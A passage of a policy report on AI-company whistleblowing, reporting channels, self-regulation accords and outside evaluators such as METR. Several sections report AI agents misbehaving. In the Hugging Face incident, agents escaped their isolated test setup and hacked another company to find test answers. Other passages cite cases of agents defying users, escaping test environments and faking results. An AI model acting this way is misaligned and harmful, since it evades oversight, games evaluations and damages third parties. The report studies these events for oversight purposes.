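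An engineer who is unsure whether to report a concern can get advice first. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, runs Third Opinion, a service that lets them ask independent experts questions anonymously and without revealing confidential information. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), AIWI also offers grants for legal defence and helps people find lawyers, some of whom work for free.

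### Company channels

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, before any other large AI developer. It already had an anonymous "integrity hotline"; Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that the company mentioned it in its reply to the Right to Warn letter that June. But according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the policy gives few specific guarantees to people who use it, and reports go through the legal team. Those lawyers would have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit, so they have a reason to play the problem down.

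Anthropic took a narrower approach at first. Its 2024 safety policy let staff anonymously report breaches of that policy to the official in charge of it, or to board members if the report concerned that official. In December 2025, the company was about to publish a general whistleblowing policy.

Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy of its own in late 2025, so its staff relied on Google's code of conduct. The code lists several places to report a concern, forbids retaliation and covers the extended workforce as well as employees. Google gave more details, including its timetable for investigations, in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The code left those details out, so staff at other companies could not compare their protection with Google's.

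| Company | Public policy in 2025 | Where a report goes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since October 2024 | Anonymous hotline, run through the legal team |
| Anthropic | General policy due in December | For breaches of its safety policy, the official in charge or the board |
| Google DeepMind | Only Google's code of conduct | Several channels listed in the code |
| Meta | None for AI | Not public |
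| xAI and Mistral | None in the middle of the year | Not public |

In a 2026 review, *AI labs' internal channels*, AIWI compared the public channels of seven leading developers. It found wide differences in what the channels cover, how they protect people from retaliation and how independent the reviewers are.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored eight companies' whistleblowing procedures in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis*. Six earned some credit for naming an impartial person or department to receive reports. Only two earned any for giving investigators enough independence, expertise and resources, and only one for promising feedback within three months. None earned any for confirming receipt within seven days or for allowing an appeal. A zero may sometimes mean that a company kept its procedure private, but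 employees are unlikely to use an appeal process they can't find out about.

In mid-2025, AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* reported that no major AI company published figures on how many whistleblower reports it received or what happened to them, although many companies in other industries did. Six months later, OpenAI still had not committed to publishing them. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a letter demanding that it stop its campaign for more openness.

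Without figures, staff have to guess whether their channel works. Some insiders told AIWI that they did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using it, and another felt uncomfortable asking how it worked. AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues.

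Internal channels still matter because many people try them first. AIWI cites data showing that three-quarters of whistleblowers who won Securities and Exchange Commission awards had first raised the problem inside their organisation. Only half of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample did so. The samples are very different, so neither share is a good estimate for AI companies, but both suggest that a company with a poor channel would lose many chances to fix a problem early.

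### Who the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, requires companies to update anonymous reporters monthly, which is stricter than the three-month standard that seven of the eight companies had failed to meet. Companies must also share reports and their responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses, so a board can't easily claim that it never heard about a problem. The law also bans some restrictive confidentiality terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

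Legislators narrowed these protections before passing the law. An earlier draft covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments also weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final law is broader in one respect, because it lowered the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from 100 people to 50.

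SB 53 gives no special protection to contractors who test models for dangerous abilities, and usually none to engineers who train models. California's general whistleblower law still protects those engineers if they report a suspected breach to the government or a manager.

California also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then present clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. If the punishment came within 90 days of the report, California law presumes retaliation until the company shows otherwise.

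The EU's AI Office launched a whistleblowing tool in November 2025 that lets people report anonymously and still receive questions from officials. Legal protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act began in August 2026, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*, so people who used the tool before then took a greater risk. The protection comes from the EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive, which requires whoever receives a report to acknowledge it within seven days and respond within three months. In some cases, such as an imminent danger to the public, the directive also protects people who go to the press. But member states' courts enforce it, so it would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco who sent evidence to Brussels and lost their job.

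The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. The Great American AI Act, a broader draft, also has a whistleblower section.

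Grassley's bill would protect an employee who reasonably believes there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. Meta, for example, used an arbitration clause to bar its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting a critical book she had published about the company. The amendment to the defence bill would go further than Grassley's original by covering contractors.

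Both versions would mainly protect the person who makes a report, without guaranteeing that anyone acts on it. Ganz and Koch think it is equally important to have an agency with the power to respond to reports and the technical skill to understand them.

### Dangers that break no law

The main gap in California's general whistleblower law is that it does not cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a new model even though its own tests show that the model, with a little manipulation, gives excellent help to someone making a biological weapon. If the release was legal, an employee who warns the government about it has reported no breach, so the law does not protect them from dismissal.

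SB 53 fills part of this gap because it covers such dangers even if no other law forbids them, but only if they are catastrophic and arise in one of the ways the law lists. LawAI gives another example, a model that helps terrorists build and use conventional explosives. An attack could kill hundreds of people, but conventional explosives are not on the list. The table compares how the laws would probably treat an employee in each situation.

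| What the employee does | California's general law | SB 53, for risk staff | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the government that a large developer broke its own published safety policy | Protected | Protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Warns the government about a legal model that helps make biological weapons | Not protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic | Protected |
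| Warns the government about a legal model that helps with conventional explosives | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Gives any of this information to the press or an outside evaluator | Probably not protected | Probably not protected | Probably not protected |

The first row shows how quickly legal protection can change. In 2025 AIWI warned that an employee who reported a breach of a company's voluntary safety policy would usually have no legal protection. SB 53 now makes such a breach illegal for large developers, so general whistleblower law protects the same report. Legislators can therefore protect more whistleblowers by giving companies more duties, without changing whistleblower law. The AI Act has a similar effect. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a danger that a developer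 has ignored is more likely to be a breach.

A few American laws already take the approach in Grassley's bill. Illinois protects any employee who reports in good faith a substantial and specific danger to health or safety, and New York has a similar rule. Federal employees have had such protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

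One objection to a broad rule is that companies need to keep some secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a rival's engineer and obtain the rival's methods disguised as a safety warning. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help others reproduce it. Federal law already lets an employee reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. As a compromise, Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious dangers, even if no law has been broken. This would keep the secrets within government, but it would not help an employee whom the government ignored.

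### When raising concerns is the job

Many of the people most likely to notice a dangerous model are those whose job is to look for one. If a safety researcher reports a bad test result and is later dismissed, the company might argue that the report was ordinary work and not whistleblowing. Lawyers call such reports duty speech. The US Supreme Court accepted a related argument in 2006, ruling that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover what government employees say as part of their official duties.

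State laws vary on whether they protect duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. California's general whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct whether or not reporting is part of the job, so the problem is smaller there than in many other places. It remains serious for dangers that break no law. SB 53 gives its special protection only to people who work on risk, whose warnings a company could most easily describe as routine. Ganz and Koch therefore want AI laws to cover duty speech explicitly.

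The law also gives little guidance to safety staff who work with outside evaluators. They have to share enough for the evaluation to be useful, but the company decides how much is too much. If it later accuses them of sharing confidential information, whistleblower law may not protect them, since an evaluator is neither a manager nor a government agency. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to the evaluators' own employees, but this would not help the company's staff.

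### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even over facts that were already public. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, about twice the maximum fine that California can now impose on a developer for one violation of SB 53.

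The press reported the terms in May 2024. OpenAI quickly apologised and promised to remove them from future agreements. Lawyers for a group of current and former employees wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing that the company's confidentiality agreements broke the commission's rules. In July the press reported that the agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop staff from reporting concerns to regulators, and published its whistleblowing policy three months later.

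This is the clearest case of a disclosure changing an AI company's conduct, but it was also unusually easy. Any journalist could read the agreement and see what was wrong with it, whereas few could tell from a training log whether a model was dangerous. OpenAI could also fix the problem easily, without delaying a product. The change made it safer for staff to speak about risks but did not itself make any model safer.

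Even without a special contract, equity can still discourage employees from reporting. According to self-reported figures cited by Ganz and Koch, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44% to 57% is equity. An engineer who loses that job could lose about $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone. Courts can probably award compensation for lost equity, but existing laws don't say so explicitly. A foreign engineer may also lose the right to stay in the country, which would make it harder to fight the case.

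Leopold Aschenbrenner's departure from OpenAI is harder to judge. The company fired him in 2024, after he had sent the board a memo about weak security. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said that OpenAI gave him a formal warning for the memo and later told him it was the reason he was fired rather than warned again. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns.

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had played no part in the dismissal. She denies the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible for an employee in this position to prove retaliation, and her coworkers can see that. It is just as hard for an outsider to show that the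 company's explanation was false.

### A public resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He posted a letter warning that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). A senior colleague at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*.

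Members of Congress quickly called for new rules, and three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill. New York City Council's speaker invited Coxon to a 5 October hearing on several AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

Coxon's letter warned about the whole industry, unlike a report that one project has skipped its review. He didn't need a hotline or an investigator, because his main claim was that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and his former colleagues could confirm that they believed this. The response to the letter suggests that insiders have considerable political influence. But he spoke after resigning and asked governments for new rules, so his case supports using insiders to strengthen state oversight more than to replace it.

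### The dismissals of October 2026

The most disputed case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR published its findings at the end of August.

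Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

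The three replied on 8 October with an open letter and separate posts, in which they denied any misconduct:

- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
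- Wang said that OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it. She said that she later opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site, which had reported on 1 September that the model might be harder to monitor.

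OpenAI defended its decision the next day, saying that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (quoted in Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the misconduct formed a pattern and went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. An internal memo praised the three researchers' work and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. But the company did not answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the researchers had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

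The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. Wang accepts that she opened an email she should not have seen, and Korbak and Balesni accept that they were in close contact with outsiders. The dispute is mainly about whether OpenAI's rules allowed what they did. The researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", so both sides may sincerely believe they are right. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish for legal reasons.

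An independent reviewer with access to the policies, messages and email records could probably settle much of this. Bot Mutiny found no sign of such a review in the coverage up to 11 October. A lawsuit might also force OpenAI to produce its evidence, but the researchers would first need to show that they had made a protected report. All three had posted on X in September about safety or the pace of AI development, well within California's 90-day period. However, a public post is not the kind of report that California protects, and a conversation with METR probably isn't either.

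In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Alex Turner, Amber Scorah and Karl Koch (2026) argued that OpenAI had policed its safety staff much more strictly than its own behaviour. Two days before the dismissals, the company had joined a White House accord that included a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The writers say they help AI whistleblowers, and Koch founded AIWI, so they are advocates in this debate. They also give little weight to the possibility that the three researchers broke a reasonable rule, but their complaint that OpenAI gave the public no evidence is fair.

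The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI was right. Researchers who know that three colleagues lost their jobs after working closely with evaluators, but not exactly which rule they were dismissed for breaking, can't be sure how to avoid breaking it and may decide to say less to evaluators. The three researchers said their former colleagues had already become afraid to speak, though nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff.

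Diekmann's game gives a rough idea of how greater fear could affect reporting. If the dismissals increased what a witness would lose by reporting from half to three-quarters of what they would gain from stopping a project, the chance that none of ten witnesses reports it would rise from 46% to 73%. The game is a more reliable guide to the direction of this change than to its size.

### What the reports changed

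OpenAI's troubles in 2026 suggest that the main weakness was in disclosing problems rather than in colleagues noticing them. According to Turner, Scorah and Koch, OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. They also describe other incidents, including attacks on an Australian health insurance site and US government websites. OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Some employees must have known about it during those weeks, but the information did not reach the public. They may have assumed that the company was handling it properly, or reported it internally without result.

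Safety staff also had limited influence over the company's main decisions. While Balesni was working to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company itself said was harder to monitor. OpenAI told the three researchers it agreed that monitoring was important and that outside auditors should work inside the company. It had already publicly committed to both, so the researchers had not yet obtained anything new with their letter.

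In 2024, Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which a technology company gives a safety team priority for a while, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows. Some of the team speak out, and the company disbands the team and announces that safety is now everybody's responsibility. This is a journalist's summary of a few well-known cases, and safety teams that keep their influence rarely make the news.

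In no public case since 2024 has an employee stopped a dangerous project by reporting it through an official channel. Kokotajlo and Coxon had visible effects, but both had left their companies and relied on publicity. This does not prove that official channels fail, because successful internal reports usually stay private and companies publish no totals that would reveal them.

From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual, anonymous totals of the reports that AI companies' risk staff have made under SB 53. These totals would show whether staff use the law. To show whether it makes AI development safer, the state would also need to publish how often an investigation confirmed the danger and how often the company then changed or stopped the work.

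## Whether AI companies can police one another

Rival companies can complain about an AI developer more safely than its own employees, who risk their jobs by reporting it. Two other dangerous industries, nuclear power and chemicals, have tried to regulate themselves collectively, with very different results.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the operators' fear that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay for a major accident at any reactor.

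INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team, which includes experienced staff on loan from other operators, spends about two weeks watching how people work. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Rees describes private annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the industry's chief executives how their plants compared. Executives with poor ratings were embarrassed in front of the people whose respect they most wanted. A poor rating could also raise a plant's insurance premiums, because the operators' jointly owned insurer considered ratings when setting them.

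These pressures did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO then sent the owner's board a damning assessment of its managers, and the company's president and chairman left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the regulator, which had powers INPO lacked.

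Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors during the 1980s. INPO's contribution is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving none for comparison, and the regulator was also becoming stricter. Peer inspectors can also miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator had stopped it.

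The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, also followed a disaster. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988 and required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and factory safety. But companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association did not require outside inspections or expel any member for breaking the codes.

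In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved their environmental performance faster than non-members. They used federal records of toxic releases from more than 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996, weighted chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not improve faster, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox argued that without penalties, a poor performer could join to improve its reputation and change very little.

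However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%. Companies chose whether to join, so this estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between members and non-members. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas routine pollution mostly harms people outside the company. Self-regulation may therefore work better for dangers that threaten the company itself.

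INPO's operators had other advantages. They bought their reactors from a few manufacturers, so they had little technology to hide from each other. Most were also regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a plant that shut for repairs didn't lose customers to the plant whose engineers had inspected it. INPO has survived the opening of some electricity markets to competition, which suggests that such a system can continue without monopolies, though they may have made it much easier to start.

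### The White House accord

AI companies made their own collective promise on 29 September 2026, when the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

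- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

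Three of these layers are parts of the company, and the other is an outside organisation it works with. None involves one developer inspecting another. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is the only part of the accord that resembles peer monitoring.

The accord is voluntary, like the June 2026 executive order on testing models before release. It creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty, but its text leaves open the possibility of later laws. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

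| | INPO | Responsible Care in its early years | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | INPO staff and engineers from other operators | The company itself | The company itself and an outside evaluator |
| Who can compare companies | INPO, the chief executives and the insurer | Nobody, in any detail | Nobody, unless evaluators share their results |
| Cost of doing badly | Embarrassment, higher premiums and the regulator's attention | Very little | None specified |
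| Who can stop the work | The federal regulator | Regulators, for breaches of existing law | Nobody under the accord |

Unlike the early version of Responsible Care, the accord requires an outside evaluator, but it lacks most of what made INPO effective. The companies could add some of it themselves, for example by asking one evaluator to rate them all and show every chief executive the results. Nvidia's signature might also matter more than the others, because a chip supplier could refuse to sell to a developer with a very poor rating. The accord does not call for Nvidia to do this, and Nvidia would lose a large customer if it did.

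### What reviewers have been able to see

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which made them less likely to give false answers but also less useful.

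OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed each other's models, and each found faults that the other might have overlooked. But neither could examine the other's training data or unreleased models, and neither had to fix what the other found. Commercial tension was also obvious just before the results came out, when Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of use, although it said that OpenAI could still run safety tests.

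A neutral organisation can see more because developers have less to fear from showing it their secrets. The main example is METR, the non-profit that helped investigate OpenAI's agents. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This pilot is the closest the AI industry has come to an INPO inspection, although participation was voluntary.

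METR's access at Anthropic grew quickly during the autumn. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's evidence fell well short of ruling out bad intentions in the models.

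The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had to rely on what the company chose to write down. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. This is somewhat reassuring, but readers would never have learned of the review if Anthropic had blocked it.

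Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that, under newer terms, six METR evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and that the company can't veto their conclusions. In November they published METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers a different risk, that AI systems would dangerously speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside review should bring such disagreements to light, since a company has an interest in deciding that it has not crossed its own threshold.

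The prospect of an outside review can also make a company examine itself more closely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the last of its four incidents of unauthorised access while gathering test records to share with METR, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed.

This access still depends on the company's consent and on staff feeling able to talk to evaluators. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers two days after the accord may have made staff feel less able to do so. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents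 defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results.

### Who detected the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face offers a rare chance to compare what two AI companies knew about the same event. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. Agents that were supposed to work separately, without internet access, got online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

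| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and the internet |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI staff to one of the hacking tests, but they decide it can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that an internal system has been compromised and begins repairs |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
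| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and contained an attack by AI agents from an unknown source |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals suspicious activity inside OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and connect the two events |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses that its models were responsible |

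Hugging Face was the first to detect and disclose the attack. OpenAI (2026) said in its statement of 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the 19 July alert, but a reader could easily miss that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

OpenAI does not seem to have hidden its part in this attack once it knew. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public the next day. By OpenAI's account, the disclosure that Koch and his co-authors criticised was late because the company had not known of its part sooner. The company had failed earlier, when information about part of the danger didn't reach the people who decided whether the tests could resume. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board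 that another team had noticed in May.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of that explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR's statement of its terms, reposted by beSpacific (2026), excluded the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own investigation. The reviewers could explain much about why the agents behaved as they did, but not why people at OpenAI had missed the warnings.

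Hugging Face noticed the attack because it was the victim, and it had no inspectors inside OpenAI. If the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network, no other company would have had anything to detect. Hugging Face also couldn't tell whose agents they were until OpenAI shared its evidence. Commercial AI models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from a hacker, so Hugging Face's investigators used a freely available model instead.

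The case shows that companies will investigate each other's failures when those failures harm them, and that they can do so quickly. Hugging Face announced the attack within three days of the last intrusion. A rival would have neither the evidence nor the motive to investigate a pathogen project that never left its developer's computers.

### When knowing more about rivals adds to the danger

Regular inspections would let developers find out more about one another, but they might also learn how close the race is. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman use a mathematical model to show why this could be dangerous. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, under these assumptions:

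- Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins.
- The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

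Consider a race between two teams with the greatest possible enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, where neither knows how capable either team is and both plan to take full precautions. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning from 1/2 to about 1/2 + d/2. But the half of races it would have won anyway now carry a risk of disaster of d, an expected loss of d/2. The gain and the loss cancel out, and for larger cuts the loss is greater. Neither team has a reason to reduce its safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

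When both capabilities are public, the trailing team will give up all its precautions if that might let it win, because it gets nothing from losing. The leader can stay ahead only by keeping its safety level no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. With a lead of 1 or more, it can take full precautions, but two teams drawn at random are closer than that three-quarters of the time. Averaged over every possible lead, the risk is about 42%. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions.

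Information is harmful here because close rivals learn from it that a small sacrifice of safety could decide the race. Enmity also raises the risk, which would fall from 42% to 23% if teams valued a rival's safe victory half as much as their own.

The model shows a danger in sharing one kind of information, knowledge of rivals' capabilities, and it makes strong assumptions. The teams compete in a single race with one winner and can't make a binding agreement. They learn about each other's capabilities but can't check or respond to each other's precautions, whereas checking precautions is the main purpose of an INPO inspection. Developers also already learn a lot about their rivals by testing released AI models, so inspections would mainly add knowledge of unreleased ones. The model is a better argument for having reviewers tell rivals about a company's precautions but not its progress than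 for ruling out inspections between AI companies.

### Trade secrets and competition law

When the danger is AI progress itself, it is difficult to check a developer's precautions without learning about its progress. To judge whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR's evaluators needed to know how fast the research was going, which is also what a rival would most like to know. They could state their main conclusions about risk freely in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to hide information that could help other developers move faster.

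Under the race model, those redactions may have made everyone slightly safer. They also mean other companies have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, and METR says much of the hidden evidence could support more than one interpretation. METR was at least able to tell readers when important evidence was missing. INPO's reports on individual plants are also confidential, but federal regulators can read them. An AI evaluator could likewise show its full findings to a government agency and publish a shorter version.

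INPO's practice of borrowing inspectors from other operators would be much riskier in AI. An OpenAI engineer who learned a better training method during two weeks at Anthropic would probably remember it back at work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute and training as commercially sensitive, and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator, which would bring Anthropic closer to review by a peer, though not by a direct rival.

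Competition law limits what the companies could do with their findings. The Sherman Act, the main American law on the subject, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. If six developers agreed to delay a type of model until it was safer, a court might treat this as an agreement to hold back a product. Their good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was harmful. If developers asked Nvidia to stop supplying a careless rival, they might be sued for organising an illegal boycott.

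Sharing safety information is legally less risky than agreeing to slow down. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that companies could generally exchange information about cyber threats without breaking the law, provided they did not use it to coordinate on matters such as prices. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A warning that a new kind of agent tends to escape its test environment would be well suited to this kind of exchange.

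Companies that want a stronger agreement can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan, but its answer does not prevent a private party from suing. Congress could exempt agreements to pause dangerous work from antitrust law. Someone other than the companies would then have to check that they were using the exemption for safety and not to keep out competitors.

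## How each kind of monitoring can be abused

People who prefer peer monitoring to state oversight often argue that central surveillance is more dangerous. Comparing the two fairly means asking the same questions about each: who holds the information, what else they could do with it, whom they might wrongly accuse, and how anyone could later undo the system.

### What a government could do with its view of the chips

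Under full state oversight, one agency would know who owned every large cluster of AI chips, how much computing each developer did, and perhaps what that computing was for. Sastry and colleagues support oversight of compute but warn that governments could use it to infringe civil liberties and entrench their own power.

The agency would hold valuable trade secrets. Developers increasingly keep secret how much compute they used to train their best models, and they hide some of the details a regulator might want even from most of their own staff. If these details leaked, rivals and foreign governments would learn how much they would have to spend to match a model. A central record of data centres would also attract spies and hackers.

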